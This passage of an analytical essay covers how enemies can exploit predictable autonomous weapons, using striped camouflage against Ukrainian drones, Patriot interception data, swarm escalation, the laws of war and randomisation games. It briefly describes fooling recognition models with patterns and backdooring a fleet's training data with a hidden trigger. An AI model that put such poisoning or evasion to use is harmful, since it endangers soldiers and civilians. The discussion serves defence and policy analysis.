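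By June 2026, Russian forces were painting vivid zebra stripes on military vehicles to confuse Ukraine's AI-assisted drones. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), the engineer Todd Humphreys explains that a striped truck no longer looks like the pictures developers used to train the drone's model. He expects any one pattern to have a "brief shelf life" because developers can retrain the model on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles.

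The published reports include expert opinion about the stripes, but no count of how many striped and unstriped trucks the drones hit. The stripes may also work better against some drones than others. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes machine vision that stores an image of a target and then follows the target. If an operator has already chosen the truck, such a program might follow it as easily with stripes as without. Stripes should work better against a program that has to recognise the truck by itself.

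Ukraine's defence ministry says its AI can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). Paint changes the texture but does little to hide the heat of an engine. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that AI software can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but needs continuous battlefield data as the enemy's methods change.

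Most of these drones still have a person who can correct a misidentification. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) states that every drone so far has needed at least one human operator. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* contradicts this with examples of drones that select their own targets, the V2U and the Geran-4, but both are Russian, and the stripes are meant to work against Ukrainian drones.

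The paint also doesn't show that Russia has learned how a particular Ukrainian model reacts. Anyone who knows that image-recognition models do badly on unfamiliar sights could have thought of it. The weakness would still be in the decision logic, but a weakness common to the technology is easier to guess than how a specific fleet will react.

An enemy can also exploit people's predictable reactions. Russia armed a few of its Shahed attack drones with real air-to-air missiles in late 2025, and has since fitted some with mock-ups. In Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*, the Ukrainian drone specialist Beskrestnov predicts that every interceptor unit will naturally try to destroy such an important-looking target. The mock-ups are meant to make human defenders waste effort, and don't depend on a software flaw.

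### Falling Patriot interception rates

The American-made Patriot is the only air-defence system in Ukrainian service that can stop Russia's main ballistic missile, the Iskander-M. It tracks the missile, predicts its path and launches an interceptor to meet it. A missile that changes course late might exploit that prediction, so reports from 2025 that interceptions had fallen look at first like behavioural hacking.

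Ukraine's Patriot systems have struggled to intercept Russian ballistic missiles because the missiles can now manoeuvre and change trajectory, according to the US Defense Intelligence Agency. Its assessment appears in the Special Inspector General's *Operation Atlantic Resolve* (2025), a report to Congress on April to June of that year, and is quoted in The War Zone's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles*. Euromaidan Press' *Russia made its missiles smarter* reports that Ukraine stopped only one of seven missiles on 28 June, but seven of 13 on 9 July. The Financial Times then reported that the interception rate fell from 37% in August to 6% in September, figures repeated in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (2025).

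A longer record makes the drop look less like the discovery of a trick. RUSI's *Iskander*, from a London defence think tank, compiles launches and interceptions up to October 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Year ago, Russia fired 28 ballistic missiles in month at Ukraine* and The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* give later figures. The sources count slightly different sets of missiles:

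| Period | Missiles fired | Intercepted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, before the summer | 128 | 20 | 16% | RUSI |
| June–September 2025 | 179 | 67 | 37% | RUSI |
| 1–24 October 2025 | 78 | 14 | 18% | RUSI |
| June 2026 | not given | not given | 40% | Euromaidan Press |
| September–November 2026 | about 331 | 26 | 8% | The New Voice of Ukraine |

The interception rate was already low before the summer of 2025, so the decline was partly a return to earlier levels after a few unusually good months. Six attacks accounted for 52 of the 67 interceptions in those months. Ukraine tended to intercept either most of the missiles in an attack or none of them. Correlated failure would produce that pattern, but so would the simpler fact that Ukraine had only six Patriot batteries and many targets had none nearby.

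RUSI considers three explanations for the later decline and doesn't settle on one. Russia may be firing the missiles on a steeper path, which makes them faster and so increases the force available for turning, which grows with the square of the speed. Russia may instead have improved the decoys that the missiles release. The third explanation is larger coordinated attacks, which RUSI finds unconvincing, partly because Ukraine seems to have done better when more Iskanders came at once.

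Of these, the decoys come closest to exploiting a predictable reaction, because deceiving the interceptor's radar probably requires some knowledge of how it processes signals. RUSI found no concrete evidence for this beyond reports of a software update. A missile that flies faster and turns harder is more difficult for any interceptor to hit, even if the missile's makers know nothing about Patriot's software. Missile Matters' *What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?* also says that unpredictable paths make predictive guidance harder, but notes that such manoeuvres are not new and that Western engineers designed their interceptors with them in mind.

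Ukraine's Air Force says that one system cannot detect all the missiles if they approach from several directions, so a city needs several radars (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective*, 2025).

By 2026 a shortage of interceptors made the figures even harder to interpret. The War Zone's *Out Of Patriot Interceptors, Ukraine Can't Down Any Ballistic Missiles Striking Kyiv* described an attack in July in which the defenders had no interceptors left. Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) also emphasises the lack of batteries and interceptors, which the war with Iran had made worse. A battery without interceptors can't stop even a predictable missile, so the 8% rate that autumn is almost no evidence about Patriot's decision logic.

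### Shared rules and ordinary countermeasures

The trading robot and the torpedoes are the clear cases of opponents predicting a shared decision rule, because outsiders worked out how the system would react and then used the same trick repeatedly. The traffic cones are another case if the cars were following a rule to stop, but they are a sensing problem if the cone simply blocked the car's view. The Marines predicted a trained model's mistakes, but only for one machine in a test. Published evidence on the striped trucks and the Patriot interceptions shows only the usual contest between weapons and countermeasures.

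None of these cases shows an enemy defeating a whole fleet of autonomous weapons through its shared decision logic. Even where a trick worked on every copy of a system, someone had to repeat it each time, with a decoy for each ship, a cone for each car, and a new series of trades for each profit. This gave the owners time to respond, although Germany did not use that time well.

Public cases may also make the risk look smaller than it is. The traders' method became public because their case went to court, and the protesters wanted publicity. A military that had found a reliable way to beat an enemy's drones would have strong reason to keep it secret for as long as it worked.

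## What harm could follow if an enemy can trigger the reactions at will?

An enemy who could trigger a fleet's reactions at will could make the weapons hold their fire, waste ammunition, attack their own side or civilians, or start a clash that nobody ordered. Some of these outcomes take more knowledge than others. The enemy can hide from a drone by causing it to apply any wrong label other than "soldier" or "tank", but turning the drone on its own side requires one particular wrong label. Starting a clash may require only a false alarm.

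### Holding fire and wasting it

*Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024), a legal study of ways to fool military AI, gives a hypothetical example of soldiers who sew a patch onto their uniforms that stops a drone's model from recognising them. The soldiers need to know only that the patch works, not whether the drone classifies them as civilians or as bushes. If a weapon cancels attacks that would kill too many bystanders, an enemy could also stop an attack by making the weapon detect civilians who aren't there. This is harder because the enemy must know about the rule and produce the right false detection.

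The owner can attack with another weapon, but must first notice that the drones missed their target. A drone that overlooked a tank column sends back much the same report as one that searched an empty valley. The owner would need another source, such as a reconnaissance aircraft, to learn that the column was there.

To make autonomous weapons waste ammunition, the enemy has to know what the weapons will attack and be able to supply it cheaply. Launching the weapons in small batches would limit the loss, but wasted shots can still kill people. Kwik gives the example of false intelligence that Britain fed to Germany in the Second World War, which led the Germans to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted only to draw the bombs away from military targets.

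Random errors are the easiest for an enemy to cause, and Kwik points out that they may be enough to make the owner withdraw the weapons. The tactic would work especially well against a uniform fleet, because an owner who stops trusting one drone has the same reason to ground all the others.

### Attacks on the weapons' own side or on civilians

To make a drone attack the side that launched it, an enemy would have to make that side's vehicles look like targets, and it can't easily repaint them. Kwik considers a backdoor more suitable. An enemy with access to the developer's training data could alter it so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. Since the weapons probably share a model, one backdoor could briefly give the enemy control of the whole fleet.

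Civilians are easier to endanger because the enemy can often reach them. In another of Kwik's examples, an enemy hands out bags at a market. The bags have a pattern that makes an automated gun turret fire on the villagers who carry them. The enemy might do this to turn the local population against the turret's owner.

The best protection is a limit that doesn't depend on recognising the target. The American C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases, automatically marks a no-fire zone around friendly aircraft. A person also checks each target before the system fires, according to Scharre. A misleading pattern would not remove the no-fire zone, although false position data might. Human checks are harder to maintain far from base. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) notes that a commander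 may choose radio silence over the ability to monitor a weapon and shut it down.

### The Patriot fratricides of 2003

American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Both shootdowns were accidents that no enemy caused, but they show how automated weapons and their operators can fail together.

On 24 March a Patriot's software mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile that homes in on radars. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft should have prevented the attack, but it failed, as it had in many training exercises. The Patriot still needed a person's approval to fire. The operator, who had less than ten seconds to decide according to ARI, an American advocacy group on AI policy, accepted the software's classification. The Patriot's missile killed the Tornado's crew. The next day a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16,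 and the pilot destroyed the radar without killing anyone.

The Army then kept its Patriots on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April one battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The crew switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an attack, but it was in automatic-fire mode and launched an interceptor at once. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why it hit that aircraft, which may simply have been nearby when the interceptor began looking for a target.

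Scharre calculates that the two fratricides made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion. With so few engagements, an underlying rate anywhere from about 2% to 52% would fit the record. The accidents were much rarer relative to the coalition's 41,000 aircraft sorties, at about one for every 20,000. But with 60 batteries monitoring the sky, there were millions of chances for a mistake.

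Scharre argues that people stopped the Patriot accidents from becoming mass fratricide. The misidentification that killed the Tornado's crew could easily have happened again, and a Patriot that nobody could halt might have kept shooting at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles.

The record supports his claim that people can stop a series of errors, but they did badly at preventing single ones. An operator approved the first shot, and a crew caused the second while following a precaution adopted because of the first. The Army also had nine days between the two shots. An enemy who could make friendly aircraft look like missiles at will might have caused many batteries to fire within minutes, before anyone understood what was happening.

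### Clashes that nobody ordered

Launching a Harpy amounts to a decision to attack, since it can't come back. But Scharre points out that a government could send a reusable armed drone to patrol a tense border before any war has begun. If the drone selects its own targets, its software may determine when the fighting starts.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes how such reactions could escalate. Two hostile swarms patrol close together during a crisis. A swarm that waits for a person to confirm that it is under attack may not survive, so both militaries let their software react within a fraction of a second, possibly by firing back. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, or a drone that malfunctions or turns sharply, could then cause one swarm to fire. The other fires back, and the commanders find out afterwards. Neither side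 could have tested the encounter beforehand, because it depends on how the two sides' software interacts.

Some of the evidence comes from commerce. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers intervened. Automatic circuit breakers suspended trading during the flash crash, but no authority can halt the fighting in a war this way.

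They also point to Cold War false alarms, which people usually had between ten minutes and several hours to check. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought five was far too few for a real first strike and reported a malfunction. He was right, as the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Two swarms reacting within a second would leave people no time for that kind of judgement.

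Large fleets make even rare mistakes likely. Suppose two sides each keep 1,000 drones in the air for 30 days, and each drone fires by mistake once in a million flying hours. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 76%. If the drones are copies that always make the mistake in groups of 100, the chance falls to about 1.4%, but 100 drones then fire together, which looks like an ordered attack rather than the malfunction a single shot would suggest. An enemy who knows what sets the drones off can cause this deliberately.

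To provoke such a clash, an outsider would need to know only what one swarm treats as an attack. Keeping the swarms farther apart would help prevent a clash, as would programming them to evade before they shoot. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement to limit encounters between swarms, but they doubt that any country with such weapons would accept the loss of military capability. They favour banning autonomous weapons altogether. ARI proposes that US law require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous attack, but it would exempt defensive systems that have to react faster. A military would probably want that exemption for a swarm under attack.

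### How likely is escalation?

Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that their scenario requires autonomous weapons on both sides. They also move rather quickly from a fight between machines to a war between states. Two swarms could destroy each other in a minute without killing anyone, and their governments would then have time to talk.

Governments have reacted calmly to at least one recent incident with stray weapons. In May 2026 three Ukrainian drones crossed from Russia into Latvia, and one exploded at an oil storage site, damaging empty tanks. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* reports that Latvia restricted flights and delivered a formal protest to Russia, which did not own the drones. The incident is only mildly reassuring, because no other machine was there to shoot back.

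*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) examines the wider question of whether AI makes war between nuclear powers more likely. Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, finds plausible arguments on both sides and no empirical evidence to choose between them. One reassuring argument is that militaries want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control over escalation, so both have good reason not to hand the gravest decisions to software they can't fully test. Another is that faster detection of an attack could give leaders more time to think.

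He expects the danger to be greatest while a technology is new and people trust it more than they should. He also expects governments to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Governments without that confidence may be tempted to automate more.

These are good reasons to doubt that a drone clash would lead straight to nuclear war, but weaker reasons to doubt that the clash would happen, because Horowitz is mainly discussing nuclear forces, where militaries are most cautious. A military that buys drones at $1,500 each is unlikely to test them as thoroughly as a missile-warning system. Horowitz also describes how a fast-moving conventional war could raise the nuclear risk, because a government that fears losing within hours might let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or plan to launch on the first warning.

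### Could known reactions steady a crisis?

Fixed reactions might prevent some clashes if both sides knew them. For example, if pilots know that an enemy drone fires at any armed aircraft that comes within five kilometres, they can stay six kilometres away. They would not know what distance to keep if the drone chose its firing distance at random.

This works only if the trigger is something the other side can see and control, such as distance, rather than the score a neural network gives to a blurred shape. Both sides must also want to avoid a fight. An enemy looking for a pretext could send a single aircraft just inside the five-kilometre limit, let the drone fire first, and accuse its owner of starting the war. A more patient enemy could stay just outside the limit and act freely there without triggering the drone.

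An owner could reasonably publish the distance and keep secret how the drone recognises aircraft. It could share such information under the "autonomous incidents agreement" that Horowitz proposes, modelled on the one that the United States and the Soviet Union made to avoid naval accidents. Under it, a government could warn others about autonomous systems in the field and explain when something had gone wrong. He expects only modest benefits because the naval agreement reduced the risk only mildly, nobody can see from outside how autonomous a weapon is, and the new agreement would work best in peacetime.

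### Who is responsible for a provoked attack?

The laws of war place their strictest duties on the attacker, who must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. If an enemy tricks a weapon into killing civilians, lawyers must therefore decide who the attacker was.

Deception is generally lawful in war, so the weapon's owner normally remains the attacker, just as an air force does when a decoy draws its bomb off course. No treaty deals specifically with tricks against AI. The Oslo Manual of 2020, which Kwik uses as a guide, makes responsibility depend on how much control the enemy gained and what it intended:

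- If the enemy knowingly directs the weapon at a target of its choice, or intends it to hit civilians or fire indiscriminately, the enemy takes on the attacker's duties.
- If the enemy merely foresees that the weapon will fire indiscriminately, the owner keeps those duties, although the enemy may be breaching its own duty to take care of civilians.
- If the two sides are contesting control, it may be impossible to hold either responsible.

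Under these rules, an enemy who hands out bags so that a turret will shoot villagers is the attacker, but one who scatters decoys near a village to save its tanks probably isn't, even if the same number of villagers die. Kwik finds it odd to rely so heavily on intention, which is more common in criminal law, and proposes a test of whether the harm was foreseeable.

In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), the retired Royal Air Force lawyer William Boothby sees a strong case for calling a defender the attacker if it takes complete control of a weapon and uses it against its owner. Deflecting the weapon probably doesn't make the defender an attacker, and he considers the many cases in between unsettled. Behavioural hacking is usually one of these cases, because the enemy chooses what the weapon senses but never controls the weapon.

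The owner can't escape its duties by blaming the enemy. Kwik argues that the owner must keep monitoring its weapons, intervene if they endanger civilians, and make them resistant to foreseeable tricks. These duties are more demanding for a uniform fleet, because once an enemy has provoked one drone into attacking civilians, the owner can foresee that the same trick will work on the rest. It would then struggle to justify launching them unchanged.

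*Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) argues that military AI raises no unique problems for holding a state responsible, though it may for individuals. Boothby, for instance, asks but does not answer who the criminal would be if one side's AI chose a target and the other side's AI interfered, causing an attack on civilians.

Applying any of these tests would require evidence of what made the weapon fire. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a hypothetical case written for lawyers, a commander redirects an incoming missile towards civilians to accuse the other side of a war crime. An enemy with that aim might want to hide what triggered the weapon. Altmann and Sauer propose secure records of the data that pass between weapons and their operators, mainly to check compliance with a ban. Such records could also help investigators identify a provoked attack, but a drone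 that blows itself up would have to transmit its record first.

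## Does building in randomness protect the weapons?

Randomness protects a weapon when the enemy has to commit to a defence before finding out what the weapon will do. It helps much less when the enemy can react in time, when the whole fleet makes the same random choice, or when the weapon has the same flaw whatever it chooses.

### Keeping the draw secret

In the route game, a drone using the best mixture takes route A with probability 2/9 and gets through about 51% of the time. An enemy who captures a drone and finds the number 2/9 in its code gains nothing, because 51% is the success rate against an enemy who already knows that number but not which route the next drone will take.

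Computer security specialists also follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which is to assume that the adversary knows the system (cited in Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018, *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*). A weapon with a good mixed strategy only has to hide each random choice until the enemy can no longer act on it. If an air-defence battery takes ten minutes to move, a drone should choose its route less than ten minutes before reaching the target. If it chose at launch and then spent an hour flying towards route A, the defender would have plenty of time to move the battery.

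The computer scientist Milind Tambe, whose team wrote software to randomise police checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport, makes a similar argument in *Police behaving predictably*. He says predicting the schedule, even with the stolen software and all its inputs, would be like matching the roll of 50 dice. With ordinary dice, the chance is about one in 10^39. The comparison holds only if the thief can't reconstruct the program's random numbers, which depends on how the program generates them.

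### What randomness costs

Designers can randomise a weapon's route, its timing, its search pattern and the order of its actions. When one option is better than the others, randomising makes the weapon perform worse on average. Suppose a drone has three search patterns, which take 12, 15 and 21 minutes to cover the same area. Choosing among them with equal probability takes 16 minutes on average, a third longer than always using the fastest. Choosing the fastest 70% of the time, the next 20% and the slowest 10% takes 13.5 minutes on average. If the battery lasts only 20 minutes, the drone can't complete the slowest pattern, so including it would make the drone less reliable.

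Sometimes it is best not to randomize at all. The Naval Submarine League's *(Somewhere in the Northern Pacific)* describes a torpedo game in which the target should always run across the torpedo's line of sight.

In *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization*, Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues used simulated drone patrols to measure how much randomness reduces performance. They assumed that the enemy knows the drone's policy and current situation, but assumed nothing about what the enemy wants. They therefore made the drone's next move as hard to guess as possible while keeping its reward for surveillance above a set minimum.

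Their measure of randomness was entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of action i. Entropy is zero when the drone always does the same thing and highest when every action is equally likely. Across ten missions with randomly generated rewards, the drones reached maximum entropy only by giving up about half of the best possible reward. When they could not give up any reward, they were completely predictable. A real drone with several almost equally good routes would lose less than half, so the experiment is better evidence that the trade-off exists than of its size.

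Higher entropy can also mean less protection. In the route game, an even split has the highest possible entropy, one bit per choice, but a defender who knows about it can hold the weapon to 40%. The 2/9 mixture has only 0.76 bits but guarantees 51%. Maximising entropy is a reasonable fallback for an owner who doesn't know what the enemy wants, which is the case Paruchuri and colleagues had in mind, but an owner who can estimate the payoffs should use them.

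### The ship and the bomber

A game from the 1950s shows how much the pattern of randomness matters. Isaacs's *The Problem of Aiming and Evasion* describes a ship trying to avoid a bomber that carries one bomb. The ship must move one space left or right each turn. The bomb lands two turns after the bomber aims it. The bomber can watch for as long as it likes before dropping the bomb, and the ship doesn't know when that will be.

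After two turns the ship can be in only three places: two spaces ahead, two spaces back, or exactly where it was when the bomber aimed. "Ahead" here means the direction of its last move. If the ship turns round with probability x on each move, the chances are:

- (1 − x)² that it is two spaces ahead, because it has to continue twice
- x(1 − x) that it is two spaces back, because it has to turn once and then continue
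- x that it is in the same place, because the second move has to undo the first. It can do this by continuing and then turning, with probability (1 − x)x, or by turning twice, with probability x², and these add up to x.

The bomber will aim at the likeliest place, so the ship wants to make the largest of the three chances as small as possible. The second chance is never larger than the third. The first falls as x rises, while the third rises, so the best x is where they are equal. Solving (1 − x)² = x gives x = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382, so the ship should keep going in the same direction with probability of about 0.618.

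| Chance of turning | Two ahead | Same place | Two back | Bomber's best chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.236 | 0.382 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A ship that follows a fixed path will be hit by any bomber who knows the path. A ship that chooses each move by flipping a coin does better, but half the time it is back where it started after two moves, so a bomb aimed there hits half the time. The best strategy is to keep going in the same direction with probability 0.618 on each move. This cuts the risk to 38%, even if the bomber knows that probability and has seen every earlier move.

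Isaacs shows that the ship can't hold the risk of a hit to one third by keeping all three places equally likely. To make them equally likely at the start, it must continue in the same direction after its first move with probability 2/3 and turn back with probability 1/3. Suppose its first move was to the left. Two moves later, it can be one space to the right of its starting point only by going right twice. It makes the first of those moves a third of the time, so to give that place a one-third chance it must always make the second. The bomber can therefore wait until the ship has gone left and then right, when its next move is certain. The ship can then be in only two places when the bomb lands, and aiming at the likelier one hits at least half the time.

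According to Ferguson's *On Discrete Evasion Games with a Two-Move Information Lag*, Dubins first solved the game in 1953 and proved that no other strategy can get the ship's risk below 0.382. Ferguson extended the result to a ship on a grid of hexagons, where it can move in three directions from each point. If the ship chose evenly among them, it would return to its starting point after two moves a third of the time. If it goes back the way it came only 17.2% of the time and takes each of the other two directions 41.4% of the time, the bomb's best chance of hitting it is also 17.2%, roughly half the risk of choosing evenly.

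The best pattern also depends on how long the bomb takes to land. If it lands after one turn, the ship should flip a coin, and the bomb hits half the time. If it takes three turns, a ship that continues in the same direction with probability 2/3 each turn limits the risk to 29.6%. Ferguson found that the ship can lower this to 29.4% by taking its last two moves into account. It should continue with probability 0.634 if those moves were in the same direction and 0.732 if they weren't. Ferguson could not say whether this was the best possible pattern, but found that no pattern could lower the risk below 28.4%.

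A drone that dodges gunfire has much the same problem, and its designers have to guess how fast the enemy's shells will arrive. If the ship uses the best pattern for a two-turn bomb and the enemy builds a one-turn bomb, the bomber can aim straight ahead and hit 62% of the time. That is worse for the ship than flipping a coin, even though the enemy doesn't know any of the ship's random choices in advance. The game also gives the bomber only one bomb, and with three it could cover all three places.

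### Random patrols at an airport and in a harbour

Police and the US Coast Guard have used this kind of randomness for years to protect places, though not to guide weapons. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) describes how Los Angeles airport used to run one vehicle checkpoint a day in a repeating sequence. Anyone who kept notes could work out where the next day's checkpoint would be. In August 2007 the airport police began using a program called ARMOR, which picks checkpoints at random but favours the roads that matter most. It models the police as choosing their probabilities first and the attacker as learning them before choosing a target, which game theorists call a Stackelberg game. An enemy who has captured a weapon's code is in the same position as that attacker.

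In the model, three dog teams on ARMOR's weighted schedule protected the airport better than six teams that patrolled at random with equal odds. ARMOR's win is unsurprising, because the program chooses its schedule to maximise the same score that the comparison uses. But the size of the gap suggests that badly weighted randomness can waste half of a force. Taylor and colleagues also had volunteers play the attacker in a game about pirates and treasure, and the weighted schedules beat the evenly random ones in every version they tried.

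The evidence from the airport is much weaker. In January 2009 police found guns in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints, which Taylor and colleagues call encouraging but "not conclusive". By then the police also had a bigger budget and ran several checkpoints at once, so they would probably have found more guns on any schedule. Nor can anyone count the attackers who stayed away.

The Coast Guard began using a similar program, PROTECT, for its boat patrols in Boston in April 2011. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) compare the patrols before and after in *PROTECT*. Under the old schedules, patrols peaked on one day of the week and dropped off on another, and the most valuable targets got more visits on some days than on others. Under PROTECT, the weekly drop disappeared and the valuable targets got steady attention. A Coast Guard team that plays the part of terrorists judged the new patrols a better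 deterrent. Crews also reported more illegal activity, but at the same time they had received better guidance on how to patrol, so PROTECT may not be the only cause. By June 2016 the Coast Guard was using it in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston, according to Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016).

PROTECT models an imperfect attacker, who chooses target i with a probability proportional to e^(λGᵢ), where Gᵢ is the attacker's expected gain there and λ measures how carefully the attacker chooses. An and colleagues set λ at 1.5, so an attacker choosing between two targets with expected gains of 2 and 0 picks the better one about 95% of the time. In simulations where crews didn't follow the schedule exactly, PROTECT's plan did better than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker. Drones would also stray from their intended probabilities,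 for example when strong winds close one route for a week, so the mixture that is best in theory may not be the best one to install.

### Fish that hunted robotic prey

An opponent who can react after the random choice is made may take away most of the benefit. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou (2022), in *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics*, tested this with 28 blue acara cichlids, a fish that hunts guppies. A robot under the tank used magnets to move artificial prey, which fled in a straight line when a fish came within 27 centimetres. Each fish had 20 trials. The prey always fled at the same angle to the predator's approach for half of the fish, and at a random angle each time for the other half.

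The fish that faced predictable prey learned to approach faster when the prey was going to flee directly away from them, which would otherwise have made the chase longer. The fish that faced unpredictable prey couldn't prepare like this, so they approached at a medium speed and accelerated harder during the chase when the prey broke towards them at a sharp angle. Both groups took about the same time to catch their prey, and Szopa-Comley and Ioannou found no clear benefit from fleeing unpredictably.

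The experiment tested a fairly weak form of unpredictability. The prey moved at only 16 centimetres a second and never changed direction after its first move, so a fish had time to see where it was going and follow. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou suggest that random escapes may work better against ambush predators, which barely adjust their path after they strike. They also cite earlier experiments in which people trying to catch virtual prey were less accurate when it made sudden, unpredictable turns. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability*, link unpredictable escape paths to survival in desert rodents.

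The fish results fit the bomber game, in which the ship is safer the longer the bomb takes to land. An unguided shell can't follow a drone that turns after the gun fires, but an interceptor with its own camera can. Random manoeuvres should therefore protect drones better against guns than against guided interceptors, unless the drones can turn faster than the interceptors can follow.

### One draw for the whole fleet

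A uniform fleet can lose the benefit of randomness if a single random choice sets the route for every drone. Suppose a computer picks one route for a raid of 100 drones, choosing A with probability 2/9 and B otherwise, and the defender can move the battery after seeing the first drone. The first drone has a 51% chance of getting through. The other 99 each have a 20% chance if the computer picked A and a 40% chance if it picked B, which averages about 36%. This is worse than using no randomness, since a fleet that always takes B gets through 40% of the time. If each drone's route is picked separately with the same odds, all 100 have a 51% chance.

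Quotas also reveal information. A planner could send exactly two of every nine drones along route A and the rest along route B, in random order. The proportion would be right, but a defender who had counted two drones on A would know that the rest of the nine were coming by B.

*Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two wildlife rangers who patrol four areas in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon. The rangers choose at random among three patrol plans, and each area gets the right amount of protection on average. But a poacher who checks one particular area in the morning can always find an unguarded area in the afternoon. If a ranger is there, the rangers must be following the third plan, which leaves two known areas unguarded in the afternoon. If no ranger is there, they are following one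 of the other two plans, which both leave the same area unguarded.

Xu and colleagues prove that some of this is unavoidable when a defender has a limited number of patrols and uses them all, because a patrol in one place is missing from another. Their remedy is to calculate how often each place needs protection, keep those frequencies fixed, and otherwise make the schedule as random as possible. This avoids the problem with the even split in the route game, because the randomness can't change the probabilities that matter. In simulations, the method came close to the best possible schedule when the defender knew which location the attacker was watching, and it did better than a schedule built on a wrong guess about that location.

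However, separate random draws make it harder for drones to work together. Paruchuri and colleagues simulated two drones that had to destroy a landmine on one of two stretches of road without communicating. If they attacked different stretches, they damaged the road and the mine survived. Independent randomness makes such mismatches more common, so the pair could use less of it. In one case, the drones had to keep 70% of their best possible reward, and cutting the mismatch penalty to a twelfth of its original value raised their entropy, a measure of randomness, from 1.87 to 2.53.

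A fleet could compromise by having each small team share one random draw. In a raid of ten teams of ten, watching the first drone would then help the enemy predict nine others instead of 99. The drones in each team could still coordinate if they had a secure way to share the result.

### Guessable seeds

Computers usually produce random-looking numbers by calculation, starting from a number called a seed. The same program with the same seed produces the same sequence every time. *Bounty Hunter* (Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze, 2026) describes a program that imitates hackers so that organisations can practise defending their networks. The program varies its attacks so that defenders can't memorise them, but the paper says such tools should also be able to repeat an attack exactly, for instance by reusing a seed, so that researchers can compare defences fairly.

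An enemy who has a weapon's software and its seed can reproduce the weapon's choices, and sometimes the enemy can work out the seed. Suppose each drone uses its launch time in seconds as its seed, and the enemy has a captured copy of the software and knows the hour in which the drone launched. That leaves only 3,600 possible seeds. Each fifty-fifty choice the enemy observes rules out about half of the remaining wrong seeds. After 12 choices, about one wrong seed remains on average, and after 20 there is almost certainly none. The enemy can then calculate what the drone will choose next.

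A long seed taken from physical noise, such as the electrical noise in a sensor, prevents an enemy from finding the seed by trying possible values. A 128-bit seed has about 3 × 10^38 of them. The choice of random-number generator also matters, because some common generators let an observer work out later numbers from earlier ones, however long the seed is.

The worst mistake in a uniform fleet would be to give every drone the same seed, because they would all make the same "random" choices in the same circumstances, and an enemy could predict the others by watching one. If each drone has its own seed, an enemy who captures one can work out that drone's random choices but not the others'.

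### Repeated tries and shared flaws

Randomness may only delay an enemy who can keep trying. If a trick works one time in ten, the chance that it works at least once in 20 independent tries is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. This is a serious weakness when the enemy needs only one success, as it might when trying to provoke one of two hostile swarms into firing first.

The odds are very different when the enemy needs to succeed every time. A tank crew facing 20 drones has to fool all of them. Even a trick that works on each drone nine times out of ten would fool all 20 only 12% of the time. Random reactions are therefore more useful for stopping an enemy from hiding than for stopping it from causing a false alarm.

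Randomness also doesn't remove a flaw that every option shares. An acoustic torpedo that zigzagged at random would still have steered towards the noisemaker. A drone that chooses its route at random still uses the same model to recognise a tank when it arrives. If paint hides the tank from that model 60% of the time, whichever route the drone takes, then a drone with a 51% chance of getting through has only about a 20% chance of both getting through and recognising the tank.

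### Randomising the recognition itself

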